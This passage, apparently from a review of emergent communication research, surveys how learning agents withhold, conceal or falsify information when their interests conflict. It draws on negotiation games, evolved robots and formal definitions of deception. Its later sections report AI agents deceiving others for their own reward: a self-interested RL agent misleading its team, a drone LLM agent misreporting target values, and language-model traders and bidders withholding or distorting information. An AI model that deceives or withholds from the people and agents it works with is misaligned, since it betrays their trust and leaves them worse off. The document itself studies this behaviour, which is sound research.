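There are also reasons to doubt that trained networks would behave this way. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a study of signalling with reinforcement learners, points out that replicator dynamics require researchers to fix the list of strategies in advance, so new ones cannot appear. The dynamics are also a limiting case that leaves out the random jumps and exploration of real training. Noukhovitch and colleagues' networks became uninformative at a bias of 180° after some early instability. Wagner's proof shows that information transfer is possible between agents with opposed interests, but the neural experiment gives no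 sign that it lasts.

### How far the cycling result extends

Calvano and colleagues' sender learns using a table with a separate row for every state, so it can change its message in state 0.40 without changing its message in state 0.45. A neural network usually treats similar states similarly, so a change in one tends to spread to its neighbours, which could disrupt the escalator. The researchers defend the table as a common benchmark that is easy to analyse. The circular game is somewhat reassuring because its networks also communicated without converging, but nobody has shown that they followed the same kind of cycle.

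The quick receiver is a stronger assumption, suited to a platform that updates its advice slowly while its users watch what happens. Calvano and colleagues also proved that their theoretical results hold for a receiver that learns gradually, if it learns much faster than the sender. Two agents that train together at similar speeds may not meet this condition. If the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, Calvano and colleagues expect less information to pass and suggest that the cycle might collapse into babbling.

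The simulations also cover only mild conflict. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the cycling sender improved on equilibria that were already informative. The proof of instability also applies to larger biases, but it does not establish the two sides' payoffs there. No one has tested in this model whether a changing code can help both sides when babbling is the only equilibrium.

Even when such a code works, it lacks the stability people expect of a language. Lewis's conventions last because each side's habit supports the other's, but on the escalator the receiver's response to each message gives the sender a reason to change how it uses that message. The messages are still communication in the strict sense, since both sides gain, but a receiver that learned the code and then stopped learning would soon misunderstand them.

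Tying messages to natural meanings may reduce drift. Calvano and colleagues gave each state a natural message and either penalised the sender slightly for departing from it or added receivers that took every message literally. The same patterns of learning appeared, and the sender came to favour the natural vocabulary. This makes the messages easier for a newcomer to read, but a newcomer that took a biased sender's messages literally would still act on its exaggerations.

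## Withholding: agents that learn to say nothing useful

The biased sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations never settled on a code, but it kept informing the receiver. In many other training runs, the sender ends up repeating one symbol regardless of what it observes. This can happen in at least three ways.

Agents may send uninformative messages for three reasons. They may have failed to find a code that would have helped them both, like the ordinary pairs in Eccles and colleagues' digits game. The sender may have no incentive to inform the receiver because it gets the same reward whether or not the receiver learns anything. Or the sender may have learned to conceal what it knows because it gets less reward when the receiver finds out. The messages can look identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A better training method may help agents find a code, but it could make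 a sender that benefits from concealment better at hiding what it knows.

Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists ask whether informative talk is self-enforcing, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether gradient descent will find a useful protocol. A silent channel could mean the answer to either question is no.

### Dividing items of unknown value

Researchers have found all three kinds of silence in versions of the negotiation game that Cao and colleagues introduced. Two agents, A and B, divide a pool of three types of item, with up to five of each type. Each agent has its own values for the items, from 0 to 10 per unit, which the other can't see. They take turns proposing a split, starting with A, and the game allows between four and ten turns. If one agent accepts the other's last proposal, each earns the value of its share. If they run out of turns, or the accepted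 proposal is impossible, both earn nothing.

The researchers could open two channels between the agents. The proposal channel, which is grounded, shows each agent what the other has proposed. The second channel carries cheap talk, in messages of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals, but each must accept or refuse the other's proposal without seeing it.

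Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents from 20 random starting points in each condition. They measured each pair's joint reward as a share of the most it could have earned. Self-interested agents reached 0.75 with cheap talk and 0.77 with no channel, and their messages mostly repeated one symbol. Prosocial agents, which share a reward, reached 0.99 with cheap talk and 0.95 without it.

If every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an agent that takes the whole pool earns 5 per item on average. Giving each item to whichever agent values it more would produce an average total of 6.82 per item. Taking everything therefore achieves about 73% of the best total, as does any split that ignores the agents' values. The self-interested agents scored close to this level with or without cheap talk.

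Prosocial agents can do much better without exchanging any information. One agent can keep the items it values above 5 and leave the rest, and the other can accept every proposal. This earns 6.36 per item on average, or about 93% of the best total. Communication could therefore add only a little, but the prosocial agents scored 0.99, which is most of the possible improvement.

Cao and colleagues attributed the self-interested agents' failure to their diverging interests and to each pair playing a one-shot game. Both explanations are plausible, but the agents' repetition of one symbol does not show which of the three kinds of silence they had reached.

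### Silence with nothing to hide

In the prosocial pairs, only agent B sent informative messages. Agent A mostly repeated one symbol, just as the self-interested agents did, although it shared its partner's reward and had no reason to conceal anything. One-way communication is enough in this game because once A knows B's values, it can work out and propose the best split, and B only has to accept. The best explanation for A's uninformative messages is that B would have gained little from learning A's values.

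Prosocial agents can also fail to communicate when they would benefit from it. With both channels open, Cao and colleagues' prosocial pairs scored 0.92, lower than they scored with no channel. The pairs could have done at least as well by ignoring both channels, and the researchers attributed the result to optimisation.

An independent re-implementation, asappresearch's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), had a similar problem in a different place. The table compares prosocial agents' scores in the two studies.

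| Study | No channel | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| asappresearch | at least 0.90 | about 0.83 | about 0.96 |

The condition that scored best in one study scored worst in the other. If the channels themselves explained the results, the order should have been the same. The second set of figures is informal, because it comes from a few training runs without a separate test, and the score with no channel was still rising. But it shows how much the scores depend on the details of training. When asappresearch gave self-interested agents both channels, the agents scored about 0.25 with the settings used for prosocial agents, and at least 0.80 with a smaller incentive to choose randomly.

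A shared reward therefore rules out concealment as a cause of silence, but not the other two causes. With self-interested agents, all three are possible.

### What failed to replicate

Noukhovitch and colleagues went back to the self-interested version of the game. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own and consulted Cao and colleagues.

Noukhovitch and colleagues' results for visible proposals were close to the original ones, though A did slightly better than B in the reproduction, while the two had divided the reward evenly in the original. With no channel, B took nearly everything in the original and A did in the reproduction. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider their result reasonable because the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses, which gives the first player an advantage. Cao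 and colleagues had suggested varying the number of turns at random to remove such an advantage, but A still dominated in the reproduction.

The results differed most with the cheap-talk channel. Cao and colleagues' agents had divided the items fairly evenly when using it, although their behaviour was chaotic and never settled. In the reproduction, the channel made almost no difference, and agent A dominated just as it did without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues spent several weeks trying to remove the discrepancy but could not.

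They argue that their own result is more plausible, since an unused channel should not turn domination into a fair split. This is reasonable, but a channel can affect training without carrying information. The channel gives each agent extra inputs that keep changing, and these might stop either agent from dominating. A fair split would then be a sign of unstable learning. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, so the two studies agree only that cheap talk did not help self-interested agents find better deals.

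### Hiding a true proposal

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the agents were struggling to invent a code by giving them a channel that didn't need one. An agent's message was now a copy of its proposal, and the agent chose whether to show or mask the number for each of the three item types. It could disclose the whole proposal by leaving all three numbers visible, which is far easier to learn than a language.

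The rewards stayed the same as before. B showed much of its proposals, but A, which was already winning, masked everything.

A had a clear reason to conceal its proposals, because it earned less in the version of the game where B could see them. A failure to find a code is unlikely to explain the result, because there was no code to find. Indifference is also a hard explanation to support. If A had earned the same whatever it showed, its choices should have drifted, and the small incentive to choose randomly would have pushed them towards showing about half of the numbers.

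B could in theory have responded by refusing every proposal that A masked. But refusing risked running out of turns and earning nothing, and Noukhovitch and colleagues found that B too easily learned to agree to whatever A proposed, which left A with no reason to reveal anything.

However, messages in the masked channel are always true, unlike in cheap talk, so the test shows what A does when it can choose between disclosing the truth and hiding it. In the cheap-talk version, A's symbols mean nothing at first, and B has to learn to read them before A has anything to hide. A may have remained uninformative because B never started listening. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that A "specifically chooses" to suppress communication. The masking test supports this claim for masked messages but does not prove it for the original symbols.

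### A winner has no reason to talk

If A's dominance in silence was the obstacle, removing it should make communication worthwhile. Noukhovitch and colleagues removed it by changing how the game ended. To accept the other agent's last proposal, an agent now had to make an identical one instead of sending a signal.

With no channel, both agents now did badly, although in principle they could have learned a fixed split without talking. When the pool contains five of each type, there are 216 possible proposals (6 × 6 × 6), so two agents choosing at random would rarely match. With cheap talk, each agent earned clearly more on average than without it. The total was still low and the learning somewhat chaotic, but both agents gained, which meets the strict definition of communication.

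Communication succeeded even though the agents still had different values, learned only from their own rewards, and played a one-shot game. Cao and colleagues' two explanations must therefore be incomplete, since both of the conditions they cite were still present.

Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication emerges only if both agents can benefit from it. The benefit to each agent depends on what it would earn in silence, as the earlier arithmetic shows. An agent that takes the whole pool earns 5 per item. If each item went to whichever agent valued it more, each agent would earn 3.41 on average. That split raises the total by more than a third but takes almost a third off the reward of the agent that had the whole pool. If both agents earn close to nothing in silence, the same split gives both a much higher reward.

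Measures such as bias leave out what each agent gets if nobody learns anything. Two games could have the same conflict over how to divide the items, but communication might emerge in only one of them because silence is worse there.

The new rule removed the winner's advantage, but it also gave the agents a coordination problem, because no deal was possible unless their proposals matched. The agents may have used cheap talk mainly to match each other's numbers rather than to reveal which items they valued. That would still be communication between self-interested agents, but it would be closer to Lewis's signalling game than to haggling. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a version in which neither agent dominates without communication and reaching some deal is easy.

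Mutual benefit is also a better guide to what agents will learn than to what they will do in every equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's two-task example, Sally told the truth because Rayco gave her no way to stay silent. A did better by masking its proposals because B accepted them anyway.

Lazaridou and Baroni report that Jaques and colleagues also found that plain cheap talk failed among self-interested agents, in games where an individual's best choice can harm the group. Without something like the masking test, negative results like this could reflect any of the three causes.

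### Choosing whether to tell the truth

In *Communication in Decision Making*, Talamini, Medvet and colleagues studied agents that did not need to invent a code. Ten agents repeatedly chose between two resources, and the reward for using a resource depended on how many other agents were using it. An agent could broadcast a message giving its current resource and the one it preferred. The game filled in the message truthfully, so the agent chose only whether to send it.

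The researchers compared three reward schemes:

- With cooperative rewards, an agent earned more the more crowded its resource was, so all ten did best together.
- With mixed rewards, an agent earned more as its resource filled up to five agents, but nothing if a sixth arrived.
- With competitive rewards, an agent alone at a resource earned 1 per step, five agents earned 0.2 each, and six or more earned nothing.

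In some runs agents could see how crowded each resource was, and in others they had to rely on messages. The researchers also compared agents that always spoke, agents that never spoke, and agents that could choose whether to speak. Each agent learned its own table of estimated rewards, unlike the agents in the experiments with IC3Net's gate, which shared weights.

The table gives the highest reward that any single agent earned over 100 steps.

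| Rewards | Crowding visible | Always speak | Choose whether to speak | Never speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No | 99.0 | 98.8 | 79.3 |
| Cooperative | Yes | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Mixed | No | 99.0 | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Mixed | Yes | 99.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Competitive | No | 25.4 | 49.8 | 69.4 |
| Competitive | Yes | 21.6 | 59.4 | 21.4 |

With cooperative rewards, agents that could choose whether to speak did about as well as agents that always spoke, with fewer messages. They spoke most in the first couple of steps, when they still had to agree on a resource, and less once they had settled, again only because they had little left to say.

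When rewards are competitive, a high maximum individual reward is a bad sign for the group. If the agents divide evenly between the two resources, each earns about 20 over 100 steps. An agent that earns 59.4 must have spent much of its time at one uncrowded resource while most of the others were at the other. Talamini and colleagues found that agents that could choose whether to speak had a lower average reward and more inequality than agents that had to speak. They concluded that this choice allows selfish behaviour.

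Some of this may be a learning problem. The mixed rewards create little conflict, because everyone earns the most when the agents divide evenly. Yet when crowding was visible, the best agent that could choose whether to speak earned 95.0, compared with 99.0 for the best agent that never spoke. The option to speak seems to have made the game harder to learn, and it may have done the same under competitive rewards. Agents that couldn't see the crowding also became very unequal without sending any messages, so inequality by itself is weak evidence of strategic silence.

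An agent moved only if it named the same resource twice in a row, first to change its preference and then to confirm it. In an example with cooperative rewards, agents spoke mostly when they confirmed a preference, which told the others where they would be. In an example with competitive rewards, they spoke less often, and mostly when they changed their preference. Such a message was true when an agent sent it, but the agent could change its mind at the next step and stay where it was.

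Talamini and colleagues suggest that agents could use this ambiguity to trick their rivals, but the rivals had some protection. For each resource, a listener received a total that counted 11 for every agent staying there and 1 for every agent that only wanted to go there. With only ten agents, a listener could work out exactly how many messages of each type were sent from the total, and so could learn to give the less reliable type less weight. The examples come from a single short episode under each reward scheme, so they illustrate selective disclosure but don't show how common it was.

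### Robots that hid their food

A sender can also give information away without sending a message. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this in simulated robots that evolved over 500 generations, in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Groups of ten robots searched an arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for every moment near the food and lost one for every moment near the poison. At most eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

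Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Its 33 genes determined how it moved and when it lit up. The researchers kept the best-scoring fifth of the 1,000 robots in each generation, then recombined and mutated their genes to produce the next. They repeated the process in 20 separate populations.

In the first experiment, the robots had to emit blue light at random, half of the time. The light still became informative because, as the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it and the area became brighter. Robots then evolved to move towards blue light. Biologists call this kind of accidental information a cue, to distinguish it from a signal, which evolved to convey something.

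The second experiment allowed light emission to evolve too. To track how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's field of view into quarters and ranked them by brightness. They then recorded how often the food lay in each one and calculated

I = (H_max − H) / H_max

Here H is the entropy of the food's position among the ranked quarters, and H_max is the entropy when brightness carries no information about that position. The index I is 0 when the light is useless for locating the food and 1 when it always indicates the food's direction.

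The information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely to contain the food, this would mean the food was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The information then fell sharply over the next 30 generations. Robots that lit up near food attracted competitors, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there. After about 50 generations, the robots were less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison or elsewhere.

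This looks like concealment because the robots' light was informative before they suppressed it. In the negotiation game, cheap talk between self-interested agents may never have carried useful information.

Yet the robots never hid the food completely. The light still carried some information in generation 500, and robots were still slightly attracted to it. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the way concealment reduces its own benefit:

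1. When blue light reveals a lot about the food, other robots follow it, and a robot that lights up near food soon has to compete for its place.
2. As more robots stay dark near food, the light reveals less, and other robots respond to it less strongly.
3. A robot that still lights up then attracts fewer competitors, so there is less selection against it.
4. Eventually, selection is so weak that it only balances the new mutations that make robots light up.

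The robots' behaviour varied widely at that point. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time. Nearly a third of robots moved away from blue light.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In another test, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual value halfway through. Robots near food then emitted light 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected under this explanation. But the total information did not fall, because the robots also became better at finding food, and having more robots near it made up for each one emitting light less often.

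The same feedback could affect agents that learn from reward. A sender has a reason to conceal information only while the receiver would act on it. Once the receiver ignores the messages, the sender earns the same reward whatever it sends. Researchers who examine only the finished agents may therefore be unable to tell whether the sender ever had a reason to conceal information. They would need to track the messages throughout training or, as in the masking test, change the game and see whether the sender starts to share information.

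### Silence in agents that already have a language

Agents built on large language models don't need to invent a code, which removes one reason for silence, but they can still differ widely in how much they say. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 such agents their own tasks and told them a message board was available, without asking them to use it or mentioning other agents. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models stayed silent, while OpenAI's Sol and Astra were among the most frequent users. The agents were not competing, so the silence of some is weak evidence of concealment.

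Teammates that communicate may still leave out important information. In *EnactToM* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that must reason about what others know, cooperative teams usually failed because a useful fact never reached the right partner. When agents also had private goals, they had to decide whether to share a fact at all. Some revealed their private goals so early that their partners could block them. Tasks with private goals were not always harder than the cooperative ones, perhaps because a private goal gave an agent a clearer plan.

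Telling agents to think strategically also does not guarantee secrecy. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studied markets in which language-model traders each had private information and could write public comments and private notes. It measured hoarding by how many more words a trader wrote in private than in public. Telling traders to be strategic widened this gap by less than one word on average. Word count is a crude measure, since a long comment can omit the one fact that matters, so a language model also judged whether each public comment revealed the trader's information, withheld it or stated the opposite. By this measure, traders were most guarded and deceptive in the first round.

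*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes withholding from false reporting by comparing an agent's message with a truthful report of everything relevant that the agent has observed. The agent withholds if its message reveals only part of what that report would, and makes a false report if it sends something a truthful agent never would. Either is strategic if, compared with telling the truth, it raises the agent's own reward without helping the group.

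In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one drone could see a whole map and reported each target's value to a second drone. Both had to put the team's total first and their own score second. The first drone could therefore keep the best target for itself without lowering the team's total, as long as the second chose the next best. It gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, often describing a target worth 2 as worth 1 or the reverse. The researchers interpret this as a calculated response to the drone's goal of raising its own score. Several of the false values steered the second drone away from the best target. But the researchers ran no comparison in which the first drone had only the team's goal, so some of the 72 may have been ordinary mistakes.

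## Misleading signals: manipulation, deception and how to recognise them

A drone that reports a target worth 2 as worth 1 has sent a false message. Whether it has deceived its partner also depends on how the partner responds and who gains from the response. Researchers who study animal signals define deception in these terms because they can't ask animals what they intend. Their definitions also suit agents trained by reward.

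### Who gains from a signal

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, described animal signalling as a contest between "mind-reading" and manipulation. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains these terms using the example of two dogs. A dog that sees its opponent's bared teeth can predict an attack and run away, which is mind-reading. But a dog that is unable or unwilling to fight can also bare its teeth to scare off an opponent, which is manipulation.

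In cue-reading, the receiver gains from information that the sender may have done better to hide. A sender can also gain by influencing the receiver in a way that leaves the receiver worse off. Noukhovitch and colleagues call both manipulation and reserve "communication" for signals that benefit both sides.

Suppose one agent is selling a used car to another, and the car is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller knows which it is and sends the message x or y, and the buyer then decides whether to buy at a fixed price. Selling a good car earns the seller 2, and selling a bad one earns it 1. The buyer gains 2 from a good car and loses 3 on a bad one. Without a sale, both get 0. Without messages, the buyer would lose 0.5 on average by buying, so it doesn't buy.

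| Case | Seller's average | Buyer's average | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages and no sale | 0 | 0 | Silence |
| The seller says x only for good cars, and the buyer buys after x | 1 | 1 | Communication |
| The seller says x for every good car and half of the bad ones, and the buyer buys after x | 1.25 | 0.25 | Communication that includes deceptive messages |
| The seller always says x, and the buyer still buys | 1.5 | −0.5 | Manipulation by the seller |
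| Selling a good car now costs the seller 1, but its behaviour gives good cars away | −0.5 | 1 | Cue-reading by the buyer |

Every case transfers information except silence and the seller's manipulation. A seller that always says x reveals nothing about the car, and the buyer loses only because it still acts on an older code.

Deception is a property of individual messages, so it can occur within a protocol that benefits both sides. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote Brian Skyrms's 2010 definition, under which a signal is misinformation if it makes the true state seem less likely or a false one more likely. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

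In the third case, when the seller says x about a bad car, the buyer's probability that the car is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller earns 1 and the buyer loses 3, whereas both would have got 0 if the buyer had known the truth. The message is therefore deceptive, even though the buyer does better by listening to x than by ignoring it.

This definition does not require an intention to deceive. Fallis and Lewis explain that the sender's benefit separates deception from accident, as intention would. If a false message earns a reward, training or natural selection will reinforce it.

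Skyrms's definition is broad, however. It compares each payoff with what the player would have got if the receiver had known the exact state, whereas the definition of communication compares average payoffs with those under silence. The two definitions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same code.

Fallis and Lewis use the three-state game to show the problem. The sender reports only that the state is one of two, so the receiver chooses a compromise. If the state is the second of these, the message raises the probability of the first from 1/3 to 1/2. The compromise is then better for the sender and worse for the receiver than the act the receiver would choose if it knew the state, so the message is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Yet the message is true, and the code raises the receiver's average payoff from 6.67 to 8.67 and the sender's from 4 to 10.

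Skyrms used games of this kind to argue that a sender could deceive with every signal it sends. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replied that such signals only leave the receiver less well informed than it could have been, without misleading it. This objection is convincing, because Skyrms's measure would count even some of the vague but truthful reports in Sobel and Crawford's model as deceptive. For example, with a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.05, the report "below 0.3" gets the sender exactly the action it wants and leaves the receiver slightly worse off.

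### Why a lie needs a listener that gains

If the seller says x for every good car and for a share q of the bad ones, a buyer that trusts x earns 1 − 1.5q on average. The seller earns 1 + 0.5q, so it gains from every extra lie while the buyer trusts x. But once q passes 2/3, the buyer would do better to ignore x. If the buyer learns to ignore it, the seller's average falls from about 1.33 to 0.

A lie therefore works only while the receiver has a reason to listen, or has not yet learned that the reason is gone. Krebs and Dawkins similarly argued that an animal that has evolved to read others gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

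The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a firefly that recognises mates by their flashes. A predator that copies the flash can lure the firefly close enough to eat it. The trick works only if the flash usually comes from a mate, because otherwise a firefly would have no reason to approach.

Noble used game-theoretic models and evolutionary simulations to test how conflict affects signalling. He found that signalling evolved only when it was in the interests of both sender and receiver. Krebs and Dawkins had predicted that conflict would produce an arms race, with manipulative senders using ever costlier signals on ever more sceptical receivers. This race never started in Noble's simplest model because receivers could ignore the signals. However, that model is a limited test of lying because senders gained nothing when receivers responded to a false alarm.

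*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) constructs games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining information transfer. A change to the car example shows how a receiver could tolerate so many lies. Suppose only one car in 100 is good, but the buyer gains 50 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. If the seller says x for every good car and 40% of the bad ones, more than 97% of x messages are false. The buyer still gains an average of 0.10 per car offered by trusting them, because it finds every good car and avoids most of the bad ones.

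### Robots that lit up in the wrong place

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, studied how misleading signals could evolve. They simulated groups of ten robots that could emit blue light, as in the later study where robots evolved to hide food, and used much the same arena.

The researchers varied two conditions that affect how far robots' interests agree. The ten robots in a group were either genetically identical or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individual robots or the best groups. They evolved 20 separate populations under each of the four combinations. For comparison, they also evolved populations of robots with their blue lights disabled.

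Genetically identical robots under group selection had the same interests, much like agents with a shared reward, but they still had to develop a signalling code. In 12 populations, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light.

The food code scored 259.6 on average and the poison code 197.0, yet no population switched between them in the last 200 generations. The worse code persisted because changing only the sending rule or only the receiving rule would have broken it.

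Lights also raised scores in the two conditions with either identical robots or group selection, but not both. They lowered scores only among unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In all 20 of these populations, robots tended to emit blue light far from the food, and in 17 of them, robots still tended to approach the light.

To test this attraction, Floreano and colleagues placed each robot 50 centimetres from a stationary one emitting blue light and checked whether it had moved closer after ten time steps. They tested each robot four times. Because they controlled the light, the test is good evidence that the light itself attracted the robots.

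Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to light began before the deception, as a response to the same accidental cue as in the later study. Robots gathered near food, so even light emitted at random was brightest there. Once this response was common, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

In this account, no robot ever signalled honestly. An accidental cue gave the others a reason to pay attention, and a deceptive robot could exploit that attention just as it could exploit trust in an honest code. Because of the cue, the robots also did not have to invent a code first, but their interests still conflicted.

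If misleading light made paying attention to it less useful, robots should have become less responsive to it. Their attraction to blue light weakened significantly in the last 200 generations but didn't disappear. Selection may have needed more time. Responding to the light may also have remained slightly useful, because the later study found that it still carried some information about food after 500 generations.

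The evidence that misleading light benefited the robots that emitted it is indirect. Robots scored lower on average than they would have without lights, so the lights did not produce communication in the strict sense. But each robot was both a sender and a receiver, so a group average can't show how much an individual gained by misleading the rest. A direct test would be to switch off one robot's light whenever it is away from the food and check whether its score falls.

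### One self-interested agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning to communicate from learning to abuse communication. They first trained a cooperative team to maximise its total reward in a grid world, where each agent saw only its surroundings and sent messages to others within range. They then replaced one member with an agent trained only on its own reward, and kept the teammates' policies fixed.

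The agents had three tasks. In the first, six agents explored an area, and each earned a reward for entering a square that no agent had visited. The second was similar, but only squares on one side of the map counted. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals and stay there, but no two could occupy the same square.

The researchers also tried a self-interested agent that couldn't send messages to the team. In a final stage, they let the teammates resume training alongside the self-interested agent that could send messages. The table gives average rewards per agent over 100 episodes.

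| Task | Cooperative team | Self-interested agent, no messages | Its teammates | Self-interested agent, with messages | Its teammates | Self-interested agent, after team retrains | Its teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 67.1 | 45.5 | 58.6 | 103.7 | 45.6 | 32.9 | 60.8 |
| Exploring one side | 52.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 90.9 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 27.1 |

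Messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112%. Without communication, it did worse than its teammates in every task, so selfish movement alone doesn't explain its success.

In the exploration tasks, the agent gained almost entirely at its teammates' expense. In the first task, the six agents' combined reward was about 339 without its messages and 332 with them. In the second, the total was about 265 in both cases. The messages did far more harm in the third task. The agent gained about 20, but each of its 15 teammates lost about 19, and the total fell from about 438 to 171.

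Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. When they applied this decoder to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced a false picture of that agent's surroundings. They also examined the teammates' internal estimates of which squares the group had covered, and found that the messages had made those estimates wrong. This second check was needed because the decoder had learned from cooperative messages, so its false picture could have meant only that the self-interested agent used a different code.

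This fits Skyrms's definition well. The messages gave the receivers a false picture, the sender gained, and the receivers lost. The agent was trained without regard for its effect on its teammates, but it was never rewarded for harming or misleading them. When the self-interested agent did not have to compete with the others for squares, its messages made no difference to performance.

The experiment introduced a conflict of interest only after cooperative training had produced a working code, so the agents did not have to establish communication while their interests conflicted. The self-interested agent also had an unusual advantage because its training followed gradients through its teammates' fixed policies, which showed how a small change in a message would affect their actions. An agent that learned only by trial and error might find it harder to exploit a team.

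When the teammates could learn again, the self-interested agent lost its advantage. The teammates' rewards recovered to between 91% and 96% of the original level, and the self-interested agent did worse than when it couldn't send messages. This strongly supports the argument that lying stops benefiting the liar once listeners can adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok left simultaneous training of both sides for future work, so the result doesn't show how a longer contest would end.

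### When a good total hides a loser

Deception is easier to notice when the team's scores fall sharply. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' circular game, a result that favours one agent over the other can look like unusually good communication.

In this version of the experiment, the sender's message was a real number instead of a symbol from a fixed set. The sender's network produced the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the message was drawn at random from it. The sender could reveal information less precisely by increasing the variance, which made its messages noisier.

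This channel had a lower joint loss than the discrete one. But at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver came close to its own target while the sender's loss was usually close to the bias itself. At a bias of 150°, for example, a receiver's loss of 5° and a sender's loss of 150° would give a joint loss of 155°. That is near the minimum of 150° and below the 180° of silence, but the sender's own loss would be 60° higher than in silence.

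Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that the receiver was extracting the sender's target "despite the sender's best efforts", which is cue-reading. No one was deceived, since the receiver's conclusions were correct.

Other common measures also don't show who benefits from communication. Mutual information rises when messages reveal what the sender knows, even if revealing it harms the sender. The false messages in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment would pass a test of positive listening because they changed what the receivers did. These measures are reasonable when agents share a reward, but when their interests conflict, researchers also need to check who gains.

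Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore looked for results in which both agents benefited. They checked whether each agent's loss was below 90°, its loss without communication, and whether it was below the bias, which is what an agent loses when the other gets exactly what it wants. For biases under 90°, the second test is stricter and measures fairness as well as benefit. At a bias of 60°, for example, a sender that loses 60° does better than it would without communication, but the receiver gets exactly what it wants.

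Across all 100 combinations of settings, the continuous channel usually left the sender's loss higher than the receiver's by about the full bias. At 120° and 150°, very few combinations left the sender better off than silence. The discrete channel was much fairer, though some of its runs at these biases also left the sender no better off than silence.

To choose among settings automatically, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed adding the squares of the two losses:

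L₂ = (sender's loss)² + (receiver's loss)²

Squaring penalises one large loss more than two moderate ones. Suppose the receiver's answer lies between the two targets, at a distance d from the sender's. The losses are then d and b − d, so the joint loss is b wherever the answer falls. The sum of squares is

d² + (b − d)² = 2(d − b/2)² + b²/2

This is smallest when d = b/2, halfway between the targets. The table compares three outcomes at a bias of 120°.

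| Outcome | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Joint loss | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer halfway between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120° | 7,200 |
| Answer exactly on the receiver's target | 120° | 0° | 120° | 14,400 |
| Silence | 90° | 90° | 180° | 16,200 |

The joint loss is the same for the first two outcomes, while the sum of squares is clearly lower for the fair one. But the sum of squares also ranks the second outcome above silence, even though the sender is worse off than under silence. At a bias of 150°, the second outcome's sum is 22,500, and silence ranks higher. The measure is therefore useful for comparing settings but can't replace checking that each agent benefits. Noukhovitch and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn that the best run it finds may still be manipulative.

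A small technical change makes the continuous result harder to interpret. In an appendix, the researchers had the sender's network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance. Both versions can describe the same distributions, but training proceeds differently. Equal steps in the logarithm multiply the variance by equal factors, and the variance stays positive.

With this change, the agents divided the losses fairly evenly in the best runs, even at a bias of 120°. Manipulation was far less common across all the settings, and overall performance improved at 120° and 150°. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that optimisation difficulties may explain the original sender's poor results.

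This weakens the claim that the receiver had overcome the sender's best efforts. The rewards and the type of channel were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. A sender that learns poorly can't protect itself, and the receiver also had the advantage of exact gradients, while the sender learned by trial and error. Before concluding that a game encourages manipulation, researchers should check whether one side is the better learner.

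The revised channel also shows that useful communication was possible at 120° despite the conflict of interest, although the agents had achieved almost nothing there with the discrete channel. The change made the sender a better learner, but the agents still had conflicting interests and still started without a shared code.

### Agents that begin with a human language

With agents built on large language models, the missing code is no longer an obstacle, but their interests can still conflict.

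In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders each saw a client's requirements and a private description of their own abilities. In one example, the client needed a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder could truthfully promise both. One could do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but needed $6,500.

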